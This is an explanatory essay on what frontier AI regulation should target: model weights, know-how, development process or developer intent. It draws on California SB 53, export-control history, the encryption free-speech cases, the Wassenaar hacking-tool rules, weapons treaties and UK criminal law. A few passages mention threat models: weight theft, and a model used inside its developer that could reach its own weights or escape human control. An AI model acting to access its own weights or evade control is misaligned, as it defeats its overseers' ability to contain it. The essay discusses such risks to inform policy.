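# What AI safety regulation should act on: model weights, know-how, the development process or developer intent

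## What a rule on AI can act on, and why software is different

AI safety regulation is law meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people use them to do damage or the systems behave in ways their makers did not want. Most of this law is very new. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and that almost 150 became law.

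The bills range from election deepfakes to biased decision software to "rogue" systems. Legislators writing bills about the most capable models must first decide what the law should act on. One option is the trained model, which is a file of numbers called weights. Another is know-how, meaning the algorithms, training recipes, code and staff skill that a developer needs to build a model. A third is the development process, which covers how a company chooses data and how it trains, tests, secures, uses and releases its models. The fourth is the developer's intent, meaning the purpose for which a person or company builds the system. A rule aimed at one of these targets can miss the other three completely, largely because AI is software.

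### The parts of an AI system

Building a model starts with training data, typically enormous quantities of text and images from the internet. Engineers choose the network's architecture, or layout (how many layers it has and how they connect), and write the training code. A computing cluster then runs the code, which feeds the network a piece of data, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Those numbers are the weights. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI act, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs (from the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). This definition matches the engineers' one fairly well.

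After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. Someone with that file and the model's architecture can run the model with far less computing power than it took to train. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimates that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training clusters contain tens of thousands.

Few people use a model's weights directly. Companies wrap the model in other software, often called scaffolding, that gives it tools, memory or the ability to run programs, and they add filters on its inputs and outputs. Many then keep all of this on their own servers and sell answers over the internet, as a hosted service. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the abilities and risks of current systems depend more and more on the scaffolding and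 on the computing power used while the model runs. The same weights can therefore be more or less dangerous depending on the system around them.

On this map, the weights are a single part. Know-how is spread across several: the architecture, the code, the methods for choosing and cleaning data, and tacit knowledge, which is what the staff can do but could not fully write down. The development process is what the company does with the parts, so it is not itself part of the system. Intent is even further removed, because nothing in the weights file records why someone made it, although the choice of training data can reveal the purpose.

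Computation is also relevant to regulation, although it is not one of the four targets. Chips are physical goods, and states can control them much as they control other machines. Lawmakers have also begun using the number of operations in a training run to decide which models count as powerful. Treating this measure as if it were itself a target causes a good deal of confusion.

### Target, trigger and duty

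Building codes often require sprinklers in buildings above a certain height. Such a rule has three parts. The target is what the rule tries to control, in this case fire. The trigger is the test for who must comply, here the building's height. The duty is what they must then do, which is to install sprinklers. In AI, a single phrase such as "model regulation" is used for all three, which makes it easy to mistake a rule's trigger for its target.

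SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers based on the computation used to train their models, but the duties it imposes attach to something quite different. The act applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It classes a developer as "large" if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

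The act then imposes duties on the company, but it does not license or ban any model. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights, governs itself internally and manages the risks of using its own models in-house. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that in-house risk. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

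Ball and Ramakrishnan described this kind of hybrid a few months before the act passed. They wrote that a statute can use a training run as its trigger and still cover all of the company's risky activities, including those unrelated to the model that triggered it. (They would prefer a trigger based on the company as well, such as $1 billion a year in AI research spending.) SB 53 goes only part of the way, because its duties fall on the company but mostly concern its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that no rule about models would address, for example, the danger of a foreign state stealing an algorithmic secret and using it to build its own powerful models. The act's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised access to weights if it results in death or injury, but it doesn't include the theft of know-how.

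Showing that 10^26 operations is a poor sign of danger is an argument against using it as a trigger. The duty to guard unreleased weights may still be sensible, and the legislature could tie it to a different test. California's legislature seems to have expected such changes, since from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who and what the act covers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

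### How export law divides the same ground

Officials who control weapons exports had to deal with intangible items well before anyone proposed controlling AI models. Their rules divide exports into four kinds: goods (physical objects), software (programs), technical data (recorded information such as blueprints, diagrams, formulae and manuals) and technical assistance (help from people in the form of instruction, training, skills or consulting). Export lawyers call the last two "technology", meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Héau and Brockmann (2024) take these definitions from an informal arrangement among 35 states on missile exports. In *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software*, they note that technical assistance often transfers tacit knowledge, which takes apprenticeship and practice to acquire.

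AI fits these categories only roughly. In 2026 Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined how they apply to algorithms, training data and trained models, all of which may count as software or technology. The category alone does little to determine whether an item is controlled, because each category has its own test. Software is controlled if a control list describes it by its technical parameters, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that the list restricts.

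A basic learning algorithm will seldom pass the "required" test because it has so many other uses. Raw data does not enable much by itself, but as developers label, trim and structure it, what they want the model to do becomes clearer from the data set. Aerial photographs with every armoured vehicle marked, for example, leave little doubt about the purpose. Some of that specificity carries over to the trained model. Many arms producers curate their own data or commission a proprietary set, which Brockmann thinks helps enforcement because it makes the resulting model easier to classify. A general off-the-shelf model has no such signs of military purpose but may still end up in a military system. According to Brockmann, controls that caught every transfer of such models would seriously disrupt AI development and ordinary trade.

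This is a problem for safety policy because the models that worry legislators most are general ones, and generality is what keeps an item from being controlled under either test. Publication has a similar effect, since software and information in the public domain are generally exempt. Catch-all controls close part of the gap by covering unlisted items bound for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. But applying them requires knowing where the item is going and what the recipient wants it for.

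Unlike a machine tool, a file can be sent abroad without passing through customs. Héau and Brockmann note that simply making technical data available on a cloud server can be a controlled transfer if the upload and download happen in different countries, even between two branches of one company. Authorities have to rely on investigations and on audits that use digital forensics, often long after the transfer. Some of the companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters.

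### Five properties of a governable target

Why do border controls work tolerably for machine tools and badly for files? Much of the answer lies in five properties. A target is governable to the extent that an authority can identify it, count it, withhold it from the wrong people and recall it once it is out, and to the extent that those people cannot easily replace it with something else. Sastry and colleagues used a similar list to argue that computing power is the easiest part of AI to govern. Theirs had four entries: detectability, quantifiability, excludability (whether the holder can keep others from using the thing) and a concentrated supply chain. They rated the inputs to training, and the finished model, like this:

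| | Detectability | Quantifiability | Excludability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Low | Medium | High |

These judgments date from early 2024 and are not based on measurements. The list also omits recall, which may be the property that matters most for software.

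Enriched uranium is a common comparison, which Sastry and colleagues discuss in an appendix. Uranium is radioactive, which makes it easier to detect at a port and lets inspectors identify the exact material from its emissions. A model file has no emissions to detect. An investigator can recognise an exact copy by its checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the checksum, and encryption hides the contents.

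Nuclear authorities record who produces material, where it goes and what becomes of it, so they can detect a theft by checking their stock against their records. If a thief takes ten kilograms, ten kilograms are missing. The same check would not detect the theft of a model, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place.

Copying a large model can take minutes, while training it takes months on a large computing cluster. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. That is 8 × 10^12 bits, so a line that carries 10 gigabits a second moves the file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Suppose the model was trained with 10^26 operations on 20,000 high-end chips, the size of an Amazon machine that Sastry and colleagues cite and that would draw more than 25 megawatts. If each chip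 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training run lasts 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or nearly five months. The same line could send the finished file more than 15,000 times in that period. A developer can stretch the 13 minutes into weeks by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights, which is a real protection, but only until the first copy has left.

Withholding model weights works up to a point. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can serve millions of people without giving any of them the file. Hackers and insiders could still steal the weights, and this is easier than stealing uranium, which is heavy and has to be carried past guards.

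Model weights, unlike enriched uranium, cannot be fully recalled once a developer has posted them for public download. Governments have shipped uranium back out of countries that held it, but copies of published weights sit on an unknown number of machines, and no order can reach them all. The provider of a hosted model can cut off a customer, or shut down the whole service, within hours. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* highlights a finding from the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, which anyone may download. The difficulty of recalling weights is one reason for this.

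Model weights do somewhat better on how hard they are to replace. Few clusters can train the largest models, just as few plants can enrich uranium, which fits the "high" for trained models in the last column of the table. But open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, according to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, and a rival can catch up faster by distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. A state that withholds one company's weights probably delays others, and the length of the delay depends on what they already know how to build.

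Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the nuclear analogy. Knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, so the non-proliferation system survived leaked designs. Published weights have no nuclear parallel, because they let a person with moderate machine learning skill skip the expensive training step entirely, as if enriched uranium could be downloaded.

All five properties describe things, but some targets of regulation, such as the development process, are activities. A development process can't be copied onto a drive, and an inspector knows where to find the company that carries it out, because the company has an address, accounts and employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten such firms at the frontier in the United States. It is less certain what an inspector would learn there. Curl and Rozenshtein give a company's internal safety practices as an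 example of something a regulator cannot easily observe, so enforcement comes to depend on whistleblowers, audits and investigations. Some know-how, such as a written training recipe, is as easy to copy as the weights and takes up far less space, but a research team's skill mostly moves when its members do.

### Intent and use

Intent is the hardest of the four targets to identify, and it is easily confused with use. Intent is the developer's purpose in building a model, while use is what someone later does with it, possibly without ever having dealt with the developer. For example, a laboratory might build a model to speed up vaccine research, and a customer might then use it to design a pathogen. A law against building weapons models would not apply to the laboratory, nor should it. The customer would be breaking a law against using AI to make weapons, but that law would prevent harm only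 if someone noticed the misuse in time.

SIPRI's account divides building a model into four stages: choosing the goals, gathering the data, choosing the method and running the training. Intent enters at the first stage, but a regulator sees only evidence of it, such as a curated data set, a contract with a defence ministry or a declaration. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish the intended uses of each new frontier model. A regulator can learn a good deal from such a declaration when the product is specialised, but it is bound to be either very long or very vague for a model that drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about virology.

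Rules about use don't require proof of what the maker intended, but they have other drawbacks. Curl and Rozenshtein lay out seven points at which a law can step in, from chip makers to end users. Rules near the chip makers are blunt, because a limit on advanced chips holds back medical research along with weapons work. Rules near the user can be precise, but someone must be able to monitor what users do. A hosting company can do this at least in part, but nobody can monitor the use of a file downloaded to a private machine. Some dangers also arise before a model has any outside users. Sastry and colleagues warn that a model running only inside the company that made it may be more dangerous there, since it can more easily get at private code and data, including its own weights.

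The risks therefore differ in where a rule could stop them. A foreign intelligence service may steal the weights or the know-how. A customer may misuse a model that works as its developer planned. A model may go wrong inside the company during development without anyone intending harm. Or the developer may intend harm, in which case rules that rely on its own reports are of very little use. Which of the four targets (weights, know-how, process or intent) suits each risk?

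## Encryption and hacking tools: controls on code and knowledge, 1990s to 2021

Governments first faced this choice with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Armies and spies had long done this with codebooks and machines, but by the early 1990s software on a desktop computer could do it too. That worried the US National Security Agency, which needs to read the foreign communications it intercepts. The State Department kept encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, so anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence.

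US officials tried to control encryption programs themselves, which landed them in court. They later tried to control the knowledge of how to write hacking tools, which brought them into conflict with computer security professionals.

### The book and the disk

In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether its export rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with several encryption programs printed in an appendix. Within three weeks the department told him that they did not. Karn then asked about a diskette that he said held the same code, and in May officials decided that it needed a licence. He appealed as far as an assistant secretary of state, lost, and sued. This chronology comes from the government's brief in the case, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*.

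Officials left knowledge on paper uncontrolled because they did not object to foreigners learning how a cipher works. They objected only to the export of software that would run. In November 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Executive Order 13026, which made the move, bases the control on the software's "functional capacity" rather than its "informational value".

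Commerce's rules had the usual exemption for public software and technology, known as the published exclusion. It exists partly because a licence cannot keep a foreign government from learning what its staff can read in a library. Clinton directed that encryption software should not count as "technology", and Commerce withheld the exclusion from it. A program that thousands of people had already downloaded therefore still needed a licence. Showing that foreigners could get the same software elsewhere did not help an exporter, because Clinton had determined that exports could do harm anyway. Posting encryption code on a website counted as exporting it, unless the owner took precautions against foreign downloads.

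People could still export code in print, though the Commerce Department reserved the right to restrict printed code that a scanner could easily read. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilt the program from it.

### Why the law separates source code from object code

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. A trained person can read source code, but hardly anyone reads object code.

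The government's lawyers thought this difference trivial. In Karn's case, they pointed out that compiling takes seconds and the press of a key, and that a user can do it without understanding the source code. Some languages don't need that step, because an interpreter turns the source code into machine instructions while the program runs. Python, the main language of AI research, works roughly this way. If the aim is to control what software does, it makes sense to treat the two forms alike, as Clinton's order did.

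The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and judges are most hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it is published. Source code has a good claim to be speech, and a much stronger one than object code, because programmers use it to explain methods to each other. Officials saw the licence requirement as a control on machines, but it meant that a professor who wanted to put code online had to ask permission to publish.

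### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Karn lost in March 1996. Judge Charles Richey thought the dispute was a policy matter for the President or Congress. He assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the code on the diskette and its explanatory comments, but upheld the control because it was directed at what the code did, not at the ideas in it. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) because the rules had since moved to the Commerce Department. It expressly left the constitutional questions undecided.

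Daniel Bernstein got further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce a message to a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the message. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show how easy it was to build an encryption system from such a function. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own. The State Department nevertheless told him he needed a licence for the code, for a description of it in English and for his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

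In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges ruled for him. The government had argued that source code loses its protection because it can direct a computer. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that a drop of functionality could not cancel the protection of speech. Otherwise, she wrote, once computers could obey spoken commands, officials could start licensing talk. (Such computers have since arrived.)

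But her holding was narrow. The licensing scheme failed because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. She did not find that all software is speech, or that the government could never license encryption code. In a footnote, the court expressed no opinion on object code, since Snuffle did not involve any. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought source code was mainly a tool, and that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt things and have no interest in the author's ideas. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rule was unlawful in his own case, but would not have struck it down for everyone.

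The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the larger panel never ruled. Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the opinion therefore has no legal force. Judges have nevertheless continued to cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook with code in it, but that the electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court said the code's function matters later, when a court weighs the government's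 reasons for the rule. The government must then show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it directly. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh speech, but found that the evidence did not settle whether it did here, and sent the case back to the lower court.

In January 2000 the US Commerce Department began letting people post freely available encryption source code without a licence, provided they sent the department a copy or the web address. It also made commercial encryption products much easier to export. The change restored most of the exclusion from export controls that Clinton had denied to published encryption code. In 2021 the department also dropped the notice requirement, except for code with non-standard cryptography. The exclusion for published material has lasted, and the US control on model weights of January 2025 did not cover published weights.

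The relaxation removed most of what the plaintiffs were challenging, but left the law unsettled. The ruling in Junger's case that source code is speech is binding in one group of states. None of the three cases produced a binding appellate ruling on whether the government may require a licence to publish source code.

### Hacking tools and the knowledge behind them

The next dispute was about programs for breaking into computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on export control lists for arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls on "intrusion software". The term means software that is designed to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that then extracts or alters data or makes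 a program follow outside instructions.

The members controlled the systems and software for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, which are products that a spyware company sells. They did not control intrusion software itself, so a victim who carried an infected laptop across a border did not violate the controls. The members also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, and the problems began with this control on know-how.

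In May 2015 Commerce proposed a US version with hardly any exceptions. Security researchers objected that it covered their ordinary work. To convince a software company that a flaw is serious, a researcher often sends it working attack code and an explanation of how the code gets past the protections. Under a literal reading of the rule, that explanation is technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it to a company abroad would be an export. Showing it to a foreign colleague in the same US office would also be an export, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export". Licences can take weeks, which is too long for a company that may have only hours to respond to an attack. Firms that pay strangers around the world to report flaws would have had an even harder time, since they often do not know the nationality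 of the person reporting.

*The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018) records that the industry's reaction led the US government to delay the controls and press the other Wassenaar states for new wording. In December 2017, the states agreed to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", both of which mean sharing information with those responsible for fixing the problem. They also narrowed the software entry to tools for creating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, and excluded programs that only install updates and do so with the owner's permission.

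Under the revised text, a researcher can send an exploit to the company that will repair the flaw, but may need a licence to send the same exploit to a spyware maker. The negotiators kept the rule on know-how workable by making it depend on why the knowledge is shared.

The Commerce Department issued its final approach in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement. The listed items stayed controlled, but a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets exporters send most of them to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception is much tighter for government customers in countries of concern to the US government. It is also unavailable to an exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without the owner's permission. Published attack tools are outside the rules, so a foreign ministry can freely download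 tools of a kind that a US company might need a licence to sell it.

### Physical and non-physical assets

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organisation, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. AI depends on both physical and non-physical assets, and Vermeer argues that states can govern physical ones, such as nuclear material, more easily than non-physical ones, such as encryption algorithms.

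The encryption record only partly fits this. Schneier's book and Karn's diskette were both physical objects, but the State Department allowed the book to be exported and restricted the diskette. The difference was how much work it took to turn each into a running program.

Bromley and Maletta define "intangible" differently, and their definition seems more useful for AI. They treat software and technical data as tangible, even when sent by email, and reserve "intangible" for the expertise people carry in their heads. They find that in past weapons programmes, software and technical data often had a limited effect unless someone also passed on hands-on knowledge, and that software, data and knowledge all often achieved less without the controlled physical goods. They add that the effect of any one transfer is hard to isolate. Encryption software was an exception to this pattern because the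 recipient needed only an ordinary computer and very little skill.

Grouping weights and know-how together as "non-physical" hides the difference that matters to a regulator. Stolen weights are ready to run, much like encryption software, but someone who steals a training recipe still has to train the model, just as someone with a centrifuge design still has to build the centrifuge.

### Are model weights speech?

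If a US agency required a licence before a developer could publish a model's weights, the developer would probably challenge the requirement in court with Bernstein's argument. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court has not settled even the older question of whether software is speech.

Rozenshtein makes the best case that model weights are not speech. In his view, code is speech only when people use it much as they use other forms of communication, so that its expressive role outweighs its functional one. Engineers do not explain ideas to each other by reading out billions of numbers, and even a skilled engineer cannot tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with sophisticated tools. Weights are far harder to read than Snuffle's source code, and far longer.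 A model with a trillion one-byte weights, printed at two characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, would fill about 670 million pages.

Rozenshtein also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's reply to Junger, which is that handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to teach them how it works, but nobody thinks this makes padlocks speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise class sharing weights as conduct rather than speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect. In fact, the court left that question open, and a district judge had ruled earlier in Bernstein's case that object code was protected.

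The case for protecting model weights as speech begins with research. Publishing weights lets other researchers examine a model and check claims about it. People cannot read weights directly, but most people cannot read a musical score either, as the Sixth Circuit noted, and scientists publish raw DNA sequencer data to inform each other even though it is unreadable to the naked eye. In 2024 a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned the Commerce Department that export controls on published weights could unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue. In the same consultation, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits restrictions on both publishing and using open models.

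Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run models, whatever scientists do with them. Nelson made a similar argument about source code in his dissent in Bernstein's case, and Fletcher rejected it. But she had extensive evidence that cryptographers wrote to each other in code. A developer would need similar evidence about weights, which would be harder to find.

A second argument for First Amendment protection is that people use models to write and learn, and it applies even if nobody reads the weights. Rozenshtein concedes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is not speech. A ban on distributing weights might similarly burden people who write or learn with the model. In 2024 he thought this mattered little, since most users reached models through hosted services. It matters more now that, as Vagle reports, open-weight models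 are surging in popularity in the United States. The legal scholar Peter Salib denies that a model's outputs are themselves protected speech, but he accepts that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

The argument from users looks stronger than the argument that the weights are themselves expression. A developer who persuaded a court that weights are speech could still lose. In 2001 the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. In 2024, in *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, the D.C. Circuit rejected a broad free-speech challenge to the federal ban on tools for getting around copyright locks.

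### A licence that could survive review

Vagle recommends that any licensing regime for weights include First Amendment protections, however courts classify weights. The failure of the encryption rules suggests fairly clearly what those protections would be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short and definite time limit, prompt review by a judge, and a censor who must go to court and prove the case for suppression. Under the encryption rules, Commerce had 90 days to decide on a licence or refer the application to the President, but there was no deadline after a referral. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department, again with no firm deadline, but could not challenge the final decision in court. Officials asked only whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

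Mark and Scher apply similar requirements to AI and add clear standards for approval and refusal. A statute on their model might list the capabilities that justify refusing a release, set a deadline for the agency's decision, and let the developer challenge a refusal in court, where the agency would have to justify it. Supreme Court justices have disagreed about whether the government must carry that burden in every licensing scheme. Clear standards would be the hardest part to write, because tests for dangerous capabilities go out of date within months. A detailed statute would soon be outdated, while a vague one would give officials the kind of discretion that undid the encryption rules.

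The legal standard would also depend on whether the tests concern the content of speech. A rule that ignores content has to serve an important government interest, while one based on content has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder to show. Whether a model passes a test for writing out biological weapon instructions depends on what its text says, so Mark and Scher advise legislators to prepare for the harder standard, which they think a good law could meet. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban that stopped a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. By analogy, the government might not have to wait for a model to cause a disaster. Mark and Scher expect judges to accept this reasoning more readily for biological weapons than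 for AI that escapes human control.

Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the current version of the paper, is more cautious. Its abstract now says only that model algorithms may have a "degree of protection", and the institute that supervised the work calls it a starting point.

Rules on the development process can also raise free speech problems, because many of them require companies to publish information. xAI has challenged a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law but, according to Lawfare, warned that xAI might still win its First Amendment claim. The company has appealed.

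### Classified research

Know-how has the strongest constitutional protection, at least when it is written down. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, because people write them in readable code, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Some lawmakers may still want to classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons data from the moment someone produces them, even outside government.

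To stop a researcher from publishing, the government would then have to justify a pure prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test from that case requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher doubt that the government could show this for most AI research without hard evidence of the danger. A paper on more efficient training, for instance, would do harm only if someone else used it to build a dangerous model, perhaps years later.

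The government has met that standard once in a case about weapons research. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge in Wisconsin forbade it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

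## Rules based on purpose and use: weapons treaties, criminal law and the EU AI Act

Negotiators fixed the controls on hacking tools by making them depend on why a researcher was sharing an exploit. Two weapons treaties depend almost entirely on purpose, several criminal offences also depend on it, and the European Commission built its first draft of the AI Act around it. All of these rules concern the purpose of whoever makes or holds a thing, so, unlike rules about use, they can apply before anyone uses it.

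### The general purpose criterion

The first modern ban on chemical and biological weapons, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, covered only their use in war. States could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A state doesn't break such a rule until it uses the weapons, and by then people are already dying. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies earlier. Its first article forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and does not list use among the banned acts.

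Medicine needs the same germs. A laboratory that tests an anthrax vaccine, for example, has to keep anthrax. The drafters therefore banned biological agents and toxins "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", whatever their "origin or method of production", without naming any organism. Arms control lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, has its own version, which treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack.

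A ban on a purpose can cover substances that are not on any list, including ones that nobody has invented yet. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. States did not add Novichoks to the chemical weapons treaty's lists until November 2019, but the treaty already banned this use because assassination is not a permitted purpose. Chlorine has never been listed because waterworks worldwide depend on it, but it counts as a chemical weapon when it is used to attack people. International investigators concluded that Syria's air force dropped a cylinder of it on a town in 2018.

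Because nobody can see a purpose, both treaties also limit the exemption to types and quantities that fit the peaceful use. A cancer researcher might need a few milligrams of ricin, but no one has a medical reason to own a drum of it. The amount someone holds is therefore evidence of what they intend to do with it. Software offers no such evidence, because one copy of a model would serve a vaccine laboratory and a poisoner equally well.

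### Why only the chemical treaty has inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to its general ban. Schedule 1 covers sarin, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no civilian use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, which plastics manufacturers use in bulk. States must declare the plants that make or handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check the declarations on site. In July 2023 the organisation confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

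The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention list the chemicals subject to inspection, but the treaty bans chemicals based on their intended purpose. A gap in the schedules therefore weakens inspection without narrowing the ban, so Novichok agents were prohibited as weapons even before they were listed.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no such lists and no inspectors, partly for political reasons. In 1972 the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. The United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought them of little military value, settled for a treaty without verification. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. States spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would put companies' secrets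 at risk and still not catch cheats. The treaty has only a small support office in Geneva.

Biology also made verification difficult. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and recognisable ingredients, so an inspector can compare what went into a plant with what came out. A biological weapons programme can regrow its stock from one vial within days, using fermenters that also make vaccines. Model weights are more like germs than chemicals because they are so easy to copy. The Soviet programme is a warning that a ban based on purpose may achieve little when nobody can check compliance.

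### How criminal law infers purpose from design

Prosecutors also have to prove what someone intended, and they can use what the person built as evidence. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans trade in tools for breaking copyright locks, such as the encryption on a DVD. A tool is banned if its maker "primarily designed or produced" it to break locks, if it has little other commercial purpose, or if the seller markets it for that use.

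These rules can apply without a developer admitting a prohibited purpose. In the DVD case that reached the Second Circuit in 2001, the defendants said that the people who wrote the unlocking program only wanted to watch films on computers running Linux. The trial judge called that motive immaterial because the program's function was to break the lock. A court can therefore judge purpose by a program's design alone, whatever the designer's actual reasons were.

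When a tool also has lawful uses, the maker's own words may provide evidence of intent. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a company that distributes software to promote illegal copying is liable for the copying, even if the software also has lawful uses. The court relied on internal messages and advertising.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act relies more directly on the maker's state of mind. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article, including a program, "intending it to be used to commit" a hacking offence. Security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, use many of the same programs as criminals, so a program's design alone often doesn't show what its maker intended. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the makers developed the tool mainly for crime, whether they sell it through legitimate channels and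 how widely people use it for lawful work.

The same act makes it an offence to supply an article while believing that it is "likely to be used" for hacking. It is unclear how this would apply to the developer of a general model with ten million users. Any one user is unlikely to commit a crime with it, but some of the ten million almost certainly will.

### The UK offence on abuse-image generators

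The UK Parliament has now applied a design test to AI models. It was already a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, including realistic AI-generated ones, but the law did not cover the models that produced them. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes how offenders take an off-the-shelf model, train it further on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks this material, found a single web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

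The final text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images, or for helping to create them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for this purpose. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offences cover a weights file on a laptop as well as a website that generates images to order. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

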